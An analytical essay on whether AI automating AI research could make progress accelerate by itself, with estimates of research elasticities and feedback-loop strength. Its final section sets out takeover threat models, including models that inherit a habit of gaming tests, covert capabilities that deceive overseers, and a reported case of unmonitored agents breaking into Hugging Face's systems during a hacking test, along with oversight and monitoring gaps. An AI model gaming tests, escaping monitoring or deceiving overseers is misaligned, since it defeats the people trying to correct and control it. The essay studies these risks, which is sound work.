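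Whitfill and Wu used 27 observations, each giving one company's headcount, average pay, chip rental price and estimated research compute for one year. When they measured research compute in raw operations, they estimated σ at 2.58, which would make labour an excellent replacement for compute. When they instead counted near-frontier experiments, which grow in size with the company's training runs, the estimate was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra labour would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

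A simplified example shows how the same history can support both answers. Suppose the price of compute falls tenfold while pay stays the same, and a company gives each researcher a hundred times as much compute. If compute is measured in operations, the company has shifted strongly towards the cheaper input, and σ is 2, because 100 is 10 squared. But suppose the company's training runs also grew a hundredfold. Each researcher can then run only as many near-frontier experiments as before, and each experiment costs ten times as much, because it uses a hundred times the compute at a tenth of the price. The number of experiments per researcher stayed the same despite the higher price, so σ is 0.

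The choice between the two estimates depends on whether useful experiments have to grow with the largest models, and the data are too weak to decide it. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, the ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. The estimates of σ would stay the same if the true ratio was higher but constant, but not if it changed over time. The assumption also fixes the number of near-frontier experiments, one of the two inputs in the second analysis, so Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the second estimate "could be badly wrong".

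The first estimate is fragile too. It drops to 1.49 when the data start in 2020, with a standard error of 0.67, and to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculate the price of compute differently. They describe these results as similar, but 0.89 is below 1, which means that adding labour alone eventually reaches a limit. Adding the size of training runs to the calculation reduced the estimate to about zero, but it shouldn't have changed the estimate at all if raw operations were the right measure.

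Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. More recent work hasn't settled the question. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) presents a theoretical model but leaves bottlenecks in experimental compute to future research.

### What past inventions cost to develop

Past inventions give more direct evidence of how large experiments need to be. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 pre-training innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 or in DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he estimated how much compute the experiments in the original paper used. The last column of the table converts some of his estimates into dollars, again at $2.50 an hour for an H100.

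| Innovation | What it does | Operations in the original experiments | Cost on H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding (2016) | Splits text into tokens | 9 × 10^18 | $16 |
| Transformer (2017) | Relates the words of a text through attention | 4 × 10^19 | $70 |
| RMSNorm (2019) | Keeps the numbers inside a model within range | 1.4 × 10^20 | $240 |
| ZeRO (2020) | Divides the memory needed for training among many chips | Negligible | Negligible |
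| FlashAttention (2022) | Calculates attention with less use of memory | 6.2 × 10^20 | $1,100 |

A quarter of the 36 innovations took a negligible amount of calculation. Many of these do the same mathematics more efficiently, so their inventors could check them without training a whole model. These innovations may still have needed many chips at once; ZeRO's inventors, for example, used hardware with the capacity of about 50 H100s. Barnett calculates that about half of the 36 would have been possible even if nobody could use more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, or more than eight H100s at a time.

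Barnett counted only the experiments that appeared in the papers, leaving out failed attempts and most of the later work to confirm that an idea holds up at scale. He also relied on published work, which may differ from what the leading companies do in private. His estimates therefore don't show that AI research needs little compute. The Transformer's $70 and OpenAI's $5 billion are compatible if it costs far more to find out which inventions belong in the next large model than to come up with them.

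Among the innovations that did need significant compute, the amount they needed grew about 2.5-fold a year. That is much faster than the price of computing fell, but only about half the yearly growth factor of frontier training runs. Published experiments have therefore grown in absolute terms but shrunk relative to frontier training runs. If the same is true inside the companies, neither of Whitfill and Wu's analyses is quite right, since one ignores the growth of frontier training runs and the other assumes that experiments must keep up with it.

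### Getting more research from the same chips

Forethought argues that research is limited by the number of experiments rather than by compute, and that AI labour can increase the number of experiments run on each chip.

The simplest way for research labour to make up for limited computing power is to run smaller experiments. If a run at a thousandth of the frontier scale is informative enough, a company can do a thousand of them with the computing power needed for one full-sized run. But developers already run small experiments, and in Whitfill and Wu's second model, a fixed ability to extrapolate from them leaves σ, which measures how easily labour can replace computing power, unchanged. For small experiments to help more than they do now, AI would have to become better than today's researchers at predicting large results from small ones.

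AI could also choose experiments better and stop unpromising ones early. If the attention team had known from the start which of its ten versions was best, it would have saved $2.9 million of its $14 million but still have needed the $10 million test. Knowing which projects to abandon would save the company the whole $14 million each time.

Forethought cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if everyone at a company were as good as its best researcher rather than its median one. *TasteVal* (2026) compares AI systems with human experts at choosing experiments. The AI under test decides what to try and interprets the results, while a separate agent writes and runs the code. The budget is 40 hours on a single H100, so a careless choice wastes scarce computing time. The test can't show whether good judgement at that scale carries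 over to a $10 million run.

More efficient code would also help. Experiments waste a lot of compute on failed jobs, debugging and waiting, and agents are already good at reducing this waste. Cunningham and colleagues point out that some of these gains have a low ceiling. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, better code can at most double its speed.

The gains from better algorithms have no such obvious limit. When algorithms become twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. But if it also uses the better algorithms to train a more capable frontier model, it can't run more near-frontier experiments than before.

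Whether these methods are enough depends on how often small-scale results transfer. Forethought responds to doubts about this with evidence from the past decade. Training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so that supply was enough for fewer and fewer near-frontier experiments. If those experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but Forethought sees no sign that it did.

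This is good evidence against the extreme view that only near-frontier experiments matter, but weaker evidence that labour can replace them, because measurements of algorithmic progress are too rough to rule out a moderate slowdown. Some of the measured progress also came from methods whose benefits grow with scale, so larger training runs may have hidden a decline in new ideas.

### An experiment that could settle it

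The cleanest test would give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, as Cunningham and colleagues suggest. A company could divide comparable projects among four groups. The first would get the usual resources, the second ten times the agent labour, the third ten times the experimental compute, and the fourth ten times both. After three months, the company would try each project's best change in a large training run and measure how much compute it saved.

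The increases need to be this large because smaller ones would produce results too similar to tell apart. If labour only doubled, the formula with equal weights predicts 1.41 times the research at a σ of 1 and 1.33 times at 0.5, a difference that would be hard to detect with a few dozen projects. With ten times the labour, the predictions are 3.16 and 1.82. No company could find ten times as many good researchers for three months, but it could run ten times as many AI agents. Cunningham and colleagues propose AI labour as a cheaper substitute for human labour in such a trial. Using AI labour would also test the kind of labour that is becoming plentiful.

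The group with ten times the labour and ten times the compute is necessary because researchers working in parallel partly duplicate one another's work. If that group made only six times the progress, duplication rather than a lack of compute would explain some of the labour-only group's shortfall.

Most of the cost would come from the large training runs at the end. Without them, the trial would show only whether labour can replace compute in small experiments, which is less disputed.

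A smaller version is already possible. *RSIGym* (2026) gives an AI research agent a fixed budget, charges it for generating data and for training and evaluating models, and stops all work when the budget runs out. Researchers can change the budget while keeping the rest of the task the same. If they also varied the number of agents, they could estimate σ at that scale.

The easiest way to estimate σ, the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute, would be to ask research managers how much faster their teams would work with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. But their answers would be guesses, and doubling is too small a change to reveal much about σ.

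### From faster coding to faster progress

In the hypothetical laboratory where coding took up 40 per cent of research time, agents that code ten times faster make research labour 1.56 times as productive. If labour and experiments have equal weights, σ is 1, and the laboratory has the same experimental compute as without agents, research output rises by a factor of √1.56, or 1.25. Algorithmic progress also becomes 1.25 times as fast if it rises in proportion to research output.

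If algorithms supply 42 per cent of the growth in effective compute, the other 58 per cent comes from growth in training compute, which the agents don't change. With algorithmic progress 1.25 times as fast, effective compute grows 0.42 × 1.25 + 0.58, or about 1.11, times as fast, even if agents write all of this laboratory's code. A year's progress would then take just under eleven months.

The table repeats the calculation for larger gains in labour productivity.

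| Productivity of research labour | Algorithmic progress at σ = 0.5 | Growth in effective compute at σ = 0.5 | Algorithmic progress at σ = 1 | Growth in effective compute at σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.56 times | 1.22 times | 1.09 times | 1.25 times | 1.11 times |
| 10 times | 1.82 times | 1.35 times | 3.16 times | 1.91 times |
| 100 times | 1.98 times | 1.41 times | 10 times | 4.80 times |

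The elasticity of substitution between research labour and computing power hardly matters while AI's help is modest, but it becomes decisive once AI makes research labour ten or a hundred times as productive. This is one reason why the elasticity is hard to estimate from experience so far.

The result also depends on the weight given to labour and the share of growth that comes from algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries account for about a third of the cost of developing a model. If labour had a weight of one third instead of one half, the same coding agents would make effective compute grow only 1.07 times as fast. If algorithms supplied 60 per cent of the growth rather than 42, the figure would be 1.15.

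METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests a much larger effect. On the simplest reading, AI use raised the pace of progress from 1 to about 1.7. For effective compute to grow that much faster, AI would have to make algorithmic progress about 2.7 times as fast. With equal weights and a σ of 1, it would have to make research labour about seven times as productive, far more than the 1.5 to 2.5 times that seemed plausible for early 2026. With a σ of 0.5, no amount of labour would be enough. If METR is right, AI was helping Anthropic's researchers far more by the autumn, or the company was getting many more useful experiments out of its chips, or algorithms and data contribute more to its progress than the example assumes.

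## When AI's contribution to AI research would make progress accelerate by itself

METR found that Anthropic improves its models about twice as fast as it used to, but this doesn't show that the pace will keep rising. Anthropic kept adding chips and staff over that period, and AI's help could double the speed of research once without increasing it further. Anthropic's definition of recursive self-improvement requires an AI that designs its successor autonomously, whatever the speed, so the doubling doesn't show that Anthropic has "largely met its own definition", as Woodhouse concluded in *The Intelligence Explosion is Coming*.

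Cunningham and colleagues use "self-sustaining acceleration" to mean progress that would keep speeding up even after a company stopped adding people and chips. They reserve "intelligence explosion" for the mathematical case in which capabilities become infinite in finite time. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) use that phrase more loosely, for AI-driven progress that compresses years of advances into months or less. Their co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic.

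### The loop

Better algorithms produce a more capable model from the same training compute. That model does more of the research, which has the same effect as adding researchers. The extra research leads to better algorithms, and the cycle repeats.

Suppose a company hires enough people to make its algorithms eventually 1 per cent more efficient than they would have been. The resulting better models add to the research effort, and that extra effort improves the algorithms by another 0.5 per cent. The next round adds 0.25 per cent, and so on, so the total approaches 2 per cent. If each round added 90 per cent as much as the last one instead of half, the total would approach 10 per cent. If each round added more than the last, the gains would keep growing without further hiring.

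The strength of the loop is the fraction that comes back each time, and acceleration can sustain itself only if that strength is above 1. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a similar measure, a "reproduction number" like the one epidemiologists use for how many people each patient infects. The strength can pass 1 before anyone notices an acceleration, and progress can be very fast while it is still below 1. A strength of one half doubles the eventual effect of whatever the company adds from outside, so a doubling of pace like Anthropic's is compatible with a loop well short of sustaining itself.

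Such a loop can easily fail to make progress accelerate, because discoveries usually get harder to make. Cunningham and colleagues build on the economist Charles Jones's 1995 model, in which the rate of discovery depends on research labour and existing knowledge. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, a 1 per cent larger stock of knowledge has raised the rate of discovery by well under 1 per cent, so steady growth has required ever more research. AI can provide more research, but each improvement in algorithms has to add enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of discovery.

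Cunningham and colleagues divide the strength of the loop into three elasticities, and the condition is that they multiply to more than 1:

return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to algorithms > 1

The return to research is the percentage by which algorithmic efficiency eventually rises when research effort rises by 1 per cent and stays at that higher level. When both have been growing steadily, the return equals the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort.

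### Putting numbers on the loop

Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both grown about threefold a year. The return to research is then ln 3 / ln 3, or 1. They measure research effort as a combination of staff, experimental compute and inference compute, weighted by spending.

To estimate how much better algorithms raise capability, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Multiplying training compute by 2.72, the base of natural logarithms, is associated with an increase of about 6.5 points. They assume that an algorithmic improvement raises the score as much as adding the compute it saves would, so tripling algorithmic efficiency adds 6.5 × ln 3, or about 7 points.

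The remaining term is the response of research effort to capability, *r*, for which there is almost no direct evidence. The condition is now 1 × *r* × 6.5 > 1, so *r* must exceed 0.154, which means that one more ECI point must add about 15 per cent to research effort. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to Opus 4.8 had made its research about 15 per cent more productive.

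Past progress gives a rough estimate of the actual figure. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. If AI has since raised research effort fourfold, which was the median answer in Anthropic's staff poll, each point added ln 4 / 16 = 0.087, or about 9 per cent. The strength of the loop would then be 1 × 0.087 × 6.5, or 0.56.

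The table shows how the result changes under other assumptions. The last two rows use Epoch AI's best guess that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year, while research effort still grows threefold.

| Assumptions | Return to research | Effort added by one ECI point | Effort needed | Strength of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourfold uplift | 1 | 8.7% | 15.4% | 0.56 |
| Twofold uplift | 1 | 4.3% | 15.4% | 0.28 |
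| Fourfold uplift, half the return to research | 0.5 | 8.7% | 30.8% | 0.28 |
| Fourfold uplift, faster algorithmic progress | 2.1 | 8.7% | 7.3% | 1.18 |
| Twofold uplift, faster algorithmic progress | 2.1 | 4.3% | 7.3% | 0.59 |

The loop sustains itself only if the staff poll was accurate and algorithms are improving at the faster rate. The poll probably overstated the uplift, and it covered people's output, whereas research effort also includes experiments. If labour and experiments count equally and can replace each other moderately well, quadrupling labour productivity only doubles research effort.

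However, an average over 16 points may understate what each point adds now. If the early models hardly helped and the whole fourfold gain came from the last eight points, each of those points added 17 per cent, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the response has been rising, because the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

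The figure of 6.5 is also uncertain. It comes from comparing different models, and if those with more training compute also had better algorithms, compute alone adds less than 6.5 points. In a note for METR, two of the paper's authors describe the whole calibration as "very loose and meant to be a first draft".

Cunningham and colleagues outline a second way to estimate *r*, based on what companies spend on running AI researchers. Studies from 2023 imply that one more ECI point is worth about as much as 15 to 30 per cent more inference compute. If inference makes up a tenth of a company's research spending, an extra point adds only 1.5 to 3 per cent to research effort, and the strength of the loop is between 0.1 and 0.2. If the return to research is 1, the loop could sustain itself only if inference made up at least half of research spending. No public data show its current share.

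Naam estimates that the loop would need to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, which also implies a present strength of 0.1 to 0.2, lower than most of the figures in the table. Together, the estimates make it likely that the loop was not self-sustaining in mid-2026, but they are too rough to show how far below the threshold it was.

### Why full automation is neither enough nor necessary

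Full automation wouldn't guarantee the intelligence explosion that I. J. Good expected. Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed number of chips. If they make themselves twice as efficient to run, the company can run twice as many, which doubles research effort. Whether progress then accelerates depends on the return to research. If the return is below 1, progress slows down even though humans are no longer a bottleneck.

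Estimates of the return fall on both sides of 1. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* compares estimates by Ho and Whitfill of 1.89 for language models and 1.26 for computer vision with one by Erdil and colleagues of 0.83 for chess programs. At 0.83, each doubling of all past research would make the software only about 1.8 times as good, which isn't enough to support the next doubling.

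Chan, Winter and colleagues calculate how fast progress would accelerate if the return were favourable. They use a return of about 1.4, the average of Ho and Whitfill's estimates for three areas of AI research. After full automation, the first doubling of software quality would take 4.5 months, and each later doubling would take 76 per cent as long as the one before. Within about a year and a half, progress would be ten times as fast as today.

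This calculation assumes that nothing else slows progress and that the return stays constant. The range for two of the three areas extends below 1, and the historical estimates may be too high because compute was growing rapidly over the same years, so some of the progress attributed to research may have depended on larger training runs. Chan, Winter and colleagues acknowledge both problems and add that the return must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches physical limits.

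Progress can also accelerate by itself without full automation, because the condition concerns how quickly AI's contribution grows. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli, a researcher at GovAI, models research in which people always keep some of the tasks. When AI's share of the tasks rises from 90 per cent to 99 per cent, the human share falls from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, so the same staff can support far more research.

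AI's contribution would make progress accelerate by itself only if two things improved fast enough. AI has to take over more kinds of task, or the remaining human work becomes the bottleneck. It also has to do more work per unit of compute, or the company spreads the same amount of AI labour over more tasks. Tadepalli separates the two because standard models treat enough weak researchers as equal to one outstanding researcher. Under that assumption, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

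Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon and the lengths of its test tasks to estimate how fast AI is taking over tasks. He estimates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 per cent of the work people still do. This gives automation a return of 3.45, well above the required 1. The return for efficiency is only 1.07, with a range from 0.45 to 2.52. When he drew all the inputs at random from their plausible ranges, both conditions held in 49 per cent of the draws.

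Tadepalli warns that this isn't a 49 per cent probability of an explosion. METR's tasks are tidier than most research, so the human part of real research may be shrinking more slowly, and the model leaves out the compute that experiments and training need. The model also describes where present trends would eventually lead, so a company could have a strength of 0.5 today and still be on a path that satisfies both of Tadepalli's conditions.

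### Narrow acceleration and temporary spurts

Cunningham and colleagues think a near-term acceleration is more likely in narrow capabilities, such as improving algorithms, than across a broad range. Agents that optimise training code get a clear score within minutes, but nobody can score a business strategy or a cancer treatment that quickly. A feedback loop in AI research could therefore produce rapid advances in software and mathematics but slow ones in medicine or management.

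Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, disputes the common assumption that general superintelligence would arrive soon after the automation of AI research. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when people target it. Narrow progress could still spread to other fields. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of an AI that, in pursuit of a benchmark score, discovers how models can learn from very little data while in use. A model that learns this way could pick up skills in fields that have no quick test.

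Acceleration could also be temporary. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each cost $50 million, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times cheaper reduces the total from $100 million to $55 million. Making it ten times cheaper again saves only another $4.5 million, because it now accounts for just $5 million of the total. Progress would speed up and then slow down, unless AI also learned to improve the other process.

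AI probably helps most with work whose results are easy to check, such as making a model run faster. New model designs are harder to check, but most of the long-run gain that Gundlach and colleagues measured came from one new design, the Transformer.

### The slower loop through revenue and chips

Cunningham and colleagues also include in the condition the loop through revenue, which pays for more chips and data. If the research loop has a strength of 0.56, the revenue loop would need to add another 0.44. Together they could then keep progress accelerating, even though neither could do so alone. This scenario depends on buying more chips rather than using a fixed stock, and nobody has good estimates of the additional elasticities.

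The two loops run at very different speeds. A company can put a better model to work on research almost as soon as training ends, but new chips and data centres take years to build. Local opposition can delay them further, and it led American developers to cancel at least 20 data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures from *The Economist* that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

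Each round of AI improving AI takes time. A large training run can take three months or more, so a company that needed a new run for every improvement could complete at most four rounds a year. Improving an existing model through post-training is quicker. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), by the philosopher Toby Ord, identifies the time per round as a neglected factor. Ord also shows that growth towards infinity in finite time is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest, and that progress can be faster than exponential without growing in this way.

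Hardware research could speed up as well. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) modelled software and hardware research together and concluded, according to Chan, Winter and colleagues, that automating both fast enough could lead to explosive growth even if some tasks remained hard to automate. A slow feedback loop may therefore matter a great deal over a decade but have little effect in the next year.

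### The case for an acceleration soon

The best argument that progress will soon accelerate is the amount of labour AI could add. Tom Davidson of Forethought estimates that fewer than a hundred top researchers drive the biggest innovations in AI today, according to Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*. Chan, Winter and colleagues calculate that OpenAI alone can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. If an agent uses 500,000 tokens to do a researcher's daily work, that is enough to do the work of 20 million researchers, with a plausible range from 2 million to 200 million.

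These numbers assume that an AI as good as an expert would cost no more to run than today's models, and that OpenAI would stop serving customers. Twenty million researchers would also be unable to run enough experiments. But even heavy losses would leave far more research labour than any company has now. Davidson and Daniel Eth also assume full automation, and put the return to research between 1 and 4. If they are right, progress would accelerate at nearly every value in that range.

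Agents may reach that level soon. Clark argues in *Import AI 455* (2026) that much of an AI researcher's work consists of tasks that take a person a few hours, which is within the time horizon of recent models. He also gave a 60 per cent chance that an AI system could autonomously build its own successor by the end of 2028. Even if AI gains that ability, progress could still be slow if the return to research turned out to be low.

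The AI research of the near future may also suit AI agents unusually well. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who compares this research to mathematics, where AI systems went from unreliable arithmetic to major results in about three years. He argues that both fields contain many easy gains for a system that is persistent enough. The comparison fits tuning training code better than running large experiments, which require far more computing power than checking a proof.

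Several forecasters brought their dates forward after METR's assessment of Anthropic. The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*, now appears to expect that a superhuman system able to fully automate AI research will arrive in 2027. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of this at a little under 50 per cent. These forecasts rely partly on the same evidence, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Mowshowitz thinks much of the change is people catching up with what the companies had already reported.

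Earlier forecasts were more cautious. In August 2025, experts surveyed by METR gave a median chance of 20 per cent that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and experienced forecasters gave 8 per cent. In another survey that year, all but two of 25 AI experts said that automating AI research could lead to an intelligence explosion, according to Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026). The two results are compatible, since an expert can think such an acceleration possible but unlikely within four years.

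### The case against

Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare research to picking apples, with AI able to reach only up to a certain height. On this view, agents quickly find the easy improvements, then achieve little more until a better model arrives. This matches how agents' progress on NanoGPT levelled off.

The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find diminishing returns in the industry's spending too, according to Noahpinion. AI progress has sped up, but each unit of it has cost more than the last. They conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. A self-sustaining loop is still possible, because AI labour might get cheaper even faster than these costs rise, but the other links in the loop would need to be stronger.

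Limited compute could hold progress back in two ways. Extra AI labour may not have enough compute to run its experiments, and algorithms whose savings grow with scale, like the Transformer, would bring smaller gains on a fixed number of chips. Either could weaken the feedback loop considerably just as AI labour became abundant.

Data may also limit progress. Chan, Winter and colleagues cite a projection that the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the present rate of progress after 2028. In biology, agents would often have to wait for laboratory results, but they can produce their own training data for mathematics and code, where a program can check the answers. A shortage of data is therefore more likely to limit an acceleration to fields like these than to prevent it.

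Chan, Winter and colleagues conclude that the gains from automation have not yet reached the threshold but are likely approaching it. That seems right, but the loop's strength could approach 1 and stay just below it for years. For acceleration to be imminent, AI's contribution must keep growing faster than research gets harder, even as experiments and human judgement become the scarce inputs.

### What the record shows

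The public record shows one clear acceleration. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI found that the highest ECI score rose about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90 per cent faster than before. In its later data, which run to September 2026, the score has risen about 14 points a year since September 2024. The rate therefore increased around the time developers turned to reinforcement learning and has been roughly steady since.

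At 15 points a year, progress would reach the threshold for accelerating by itself only if better models multiplied research effort about tenfold every year. An effect close to that size should eventually show up in the scores, but Naam sees no sign of it in public data. However, the steady public trend covers only released models, whereas the Anthropic index that METR relied on includes unreleased ones. The public trend may therefore show an acceleration late, particularly because companies held back some of their strongest models in 2026.

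The trend also fits two different accounts of progress. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, the figure of 6.5 implies a rise of about 17 points a year, close to the observed trend. If efficiency grows tenfold a year and training compute hardly grows, it implies 15 points, which is equally close. The return to research is about 1 in the first case but could be about 2 in the second, which would halve the threshold. Outsiders can't tell which account is right without knowing how much compute recent models took to train.

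### The data that would settle it

Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish many figures, including the training compute of models released since 2024. They consider three unknowns the most important: how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing inside the companies; how companies divide research spending among people, data and the different uses of compute; and how much AI contributes directly to research.

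| Data requested | What it would help to estimate |
|---|---|
| Training compute since 2024, with algorithmic efficiency at several scales | The return to research, and how much of it depends on larger runs |
| Staff numbers by seniority, with researchers separate from engineers | Growth in human research labour |
| Spending on experiments, by research area and over time | Whether experiments are becoming the bottleneck |
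| Spending on inference for research | How much AI labour companies use |
| Total research spending, with an index of input prices | Growth in research effort as a whole |
| The share of technical advances produced by AI, and its results on real training problems | The response of research effort to capability |
| Spending on data, and compute used after pre-training | How far progress depends on data and reinforcement learning |

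Tadepalli would put efficiency first because, in his simulations, knowing how fast it improves would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, more than all his other inputs combined. He needs estimates of how efficiently models run, but most published estimates concern training. A company could measure running efficiency by recording each quarter how much inference compute its best system needs to complete the same set of research tasks.

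Cunningham and colleagues want a randomised trial to measure how much extra capability increases research effort. A company could run one by giving a new model to a random half of its research teams first. If the new model scored two ECI points higher than the old one, those teams would have to get about a third more research done than the others for the loop to reach the threshold, assuming a return to research of 1.

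## At what point AI-run AI research becomes a takeover risk

Even if AI research at a company began to accelerate by itself, the people in charge could still decide what to build and when to stop. In a takeover, AI systems, or a few people using them, seize decisive power over human institutions without legitimate consent. Several more things would have to happen before faster research led to a takeover, and any of them might not happen.

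### The argument, link by link

The first step in the argument for takeover risk is that AI does enough research to speed up progress considerably. The acceleration doesn't have to sustain itself, because even a few years at several times the present pace would strain testing and oversight. This step fails if experiments, chips or human judgement keep the pace near today's. To a lesser degree, it has already happened at Anthropic, where METR found that models were improving about twice as fast as before and attributed most of the change to AI.

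Capability then has to advance faster than testing and oversight. Suppose a company finishes a new model every six months and needs three months to test it. If research becomes five times as fast but testing takes as long as before, a new model arrives about every five weeks, and two later generations exist before the tests on the first are complete. This assumes that the company doesn't wait for each model's tests to finish before moving on. If it did wait, testing would become the bottleneck and much of the acceleration would disappear. Competition is the main reason a company might not wait. AI might also speed up the testing.

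The next requirement is that the AI systems have goals their developers didn't intend, or that a small group of people controls them. Anthropic warns that misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from developers' intentions, is rare in today's models but could compound as models build their successors, becoming more frequent and less understood until people lose control.

A model that has learned in training to make its results look better than they are could select training data for its successor that rewards the same habit. The successor would have the habit more strongly and would help write the tests for the next model. This could happen without any of the models planning it. But a habit of cheating on tests is very different from a goal that requires power over governments, and the argument for takeover risk fails if developers correct such habits faster than they spread, or if different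 flaws never produce a common aim.

A small group could use perfectly obedient AI to take over. Today, a company head who wanted to misuse the company's research would need many researchers to cooperate, and any of them could refuse or tell someone. Chan and colleagues warn that if automation leaves far fewer researchers, decisions about dangerous capabilities could fall to a handful of people with few checks on them. Thieves could also gain control of a model by stealing its weights. This kind of takeover fails if important actions need approval from several people and outsiders can see the records.

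For a takeover, the AI systems or whoever controls them must then gain a decisive advantage. Faster research makes a given lead more valuable. If everyone moves five times as fast, a company three months ahead of its rivals has a lead equal to fifteen months of progress at today's pace. The company or its AI systems must still turn that lead into power over armies, money or infrastructure. That is harder if rivals and governments have AI that is nearly as good, or if the plan depends on factories and weapons that take years to build.

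Finally, they have to use the advantage. A group might hold back for fear of failure or retaliation, and an AI system might never pursue a goal that required a takeover. Because one successful attempt is enough, these possibilities are less reassuring the longer the advantage lasts.

Modest disagreements about these five links produce large disagreements about the overall risk. Someone who gives each link a 50 per cent chance, if the earlier ones hold, gets a 3 per cent chance of takeover by this route, while someone who gives each link 80 per cent gets 33 per cent. Mowshowitz is more pessimistic and expects that full recursive self-improvement, if it came within a year or so, would probably kill everyone. Anthropic says it is least certain about how the alignment problem would turn out in that case. There are no past cases from which to estimate any of these chances.

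### The oversight gap

The second of the five links is the easiest for companies to measure and influence. Chan and colleagues define oversight of AI research as understanding the process and exercising informed control over it. The oversight gap is any shortfall in that understanding or control.

Automation can give people more work to check, make them less familiar with it, and leave the review to fewer, more hurried people. It can also raise the stakes of each decision if the next model is a bigger step than the last. AI-run research may produce results that people find hard to follow, for example because they use new mathematics. But agents could also take over routine work and leave researchers more time for review, though a company might use that time to advance capabilities instead.

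A developer that is able to oversee an AI system may still fail to do so. In July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later admitted that nobody had been monitoring the model that escaped, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. The company now requires closer monitoring, which follows a model's output token by token, for its most capable training runs. This adds about 20 per cent to the compute, so a company with a fixed number of chips can do about 17 per cent less training, a loss that would matter to a developer in a close race.

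Anthropic aims for what it calls an "eyes on everything" state, in which it logs all critical AI development activity and AI systems search the logs for threats. At its present scale it has little choice but to use AI for this, since people at the company read almost none of the transcripts that its monitoring flags. But this makes the quality of oversight depend on AI too. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, even includes a review by Claude of the company's assessment of the risk from Claude. Such a review may well find mistakes, but it can't replace a check by someone whose judgement doesn't depend on the model.

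The same report begins its argument about misalignment with the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which are the skills needed to do harm unnoticed. The advantage of this argument is that it holds whatever goals a model has. Once models are capable enough to deceive their overseers, the company has to show that they have no tendency to do so, which is much harder. One limitation Anthropic lists is that its models may already have stronger covert capabilities than it believes.

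### Five candidate thresholds

The table compares five points at which AI-run research might become dangerous. The last column lists possible tests, most of which would be expensive.

| Threshold | Why it might matter for takeover | What would show that a company had crossed it |
|---|---|---|
| AI can replace an entry-level researcher | Agents get wide access to code and training systems, and staff see less of the detail | Agents complete the assignments of new recruits for several months, at a similar cost and with no more help |
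| AI doubles the pace of progress | Everyone has half as long to test each advance and respond to it | Capability scores over several generations, with an estimate of the pace without AI |
| AI can replace all researchers | Leaders no longer depend on staff who might notice a problem or refuse to help | Research continues at full speed for months while the researchers stand aside |
| AI builds a frontier successor without people | Nobody may understand why the new model behaves as it does | Records of a complete project in which people made no design decisions |
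| People can no longer check the work | The company can't distinguish a safe model from one that only appears safe | Reviewers and their tools repeatedly miss sabotage that testers have planted |

A threshold set at replacing an entry-level researcher has the advantage of coming early. Anthropic added this threshold to its policy in March 2025 (Anthropic, 2026). If a model had crossed it, the company would have had to set out the main risks from misaligned models and explain how it had reduced them. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but added that ruling this out was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later it replaced the whole policy. Comparing an agent with a junior colleague tends to require subjective judgement, because agents exceed new recruits at some tasks and fall far short at others.

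Doubling the pace is easier to measure, but its effect on safety depends on the starting point. Doubling a slow pace may still leave plenty of time for testing, but the present pace may already be too fast. Replacing every researcher matters most for takeover by a small group, since it removes the people who could object. It may also be hard to recognise, because a company could keep its researchers long after it stopped needing them.

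The fourth threshold should be limited to frontier models. In the RSI Arena test, agents turned a raw model into a working assistant without human help, and this led to no loss of control. But if a system did the same for a model more capable than itself, its developers would have to rely on its account of what it had built. METR found few fully autonomous contributions to research at Anthropic, but The Indian Express quotes METR as seeing "some signs" that such contributions will soon play a larger role.

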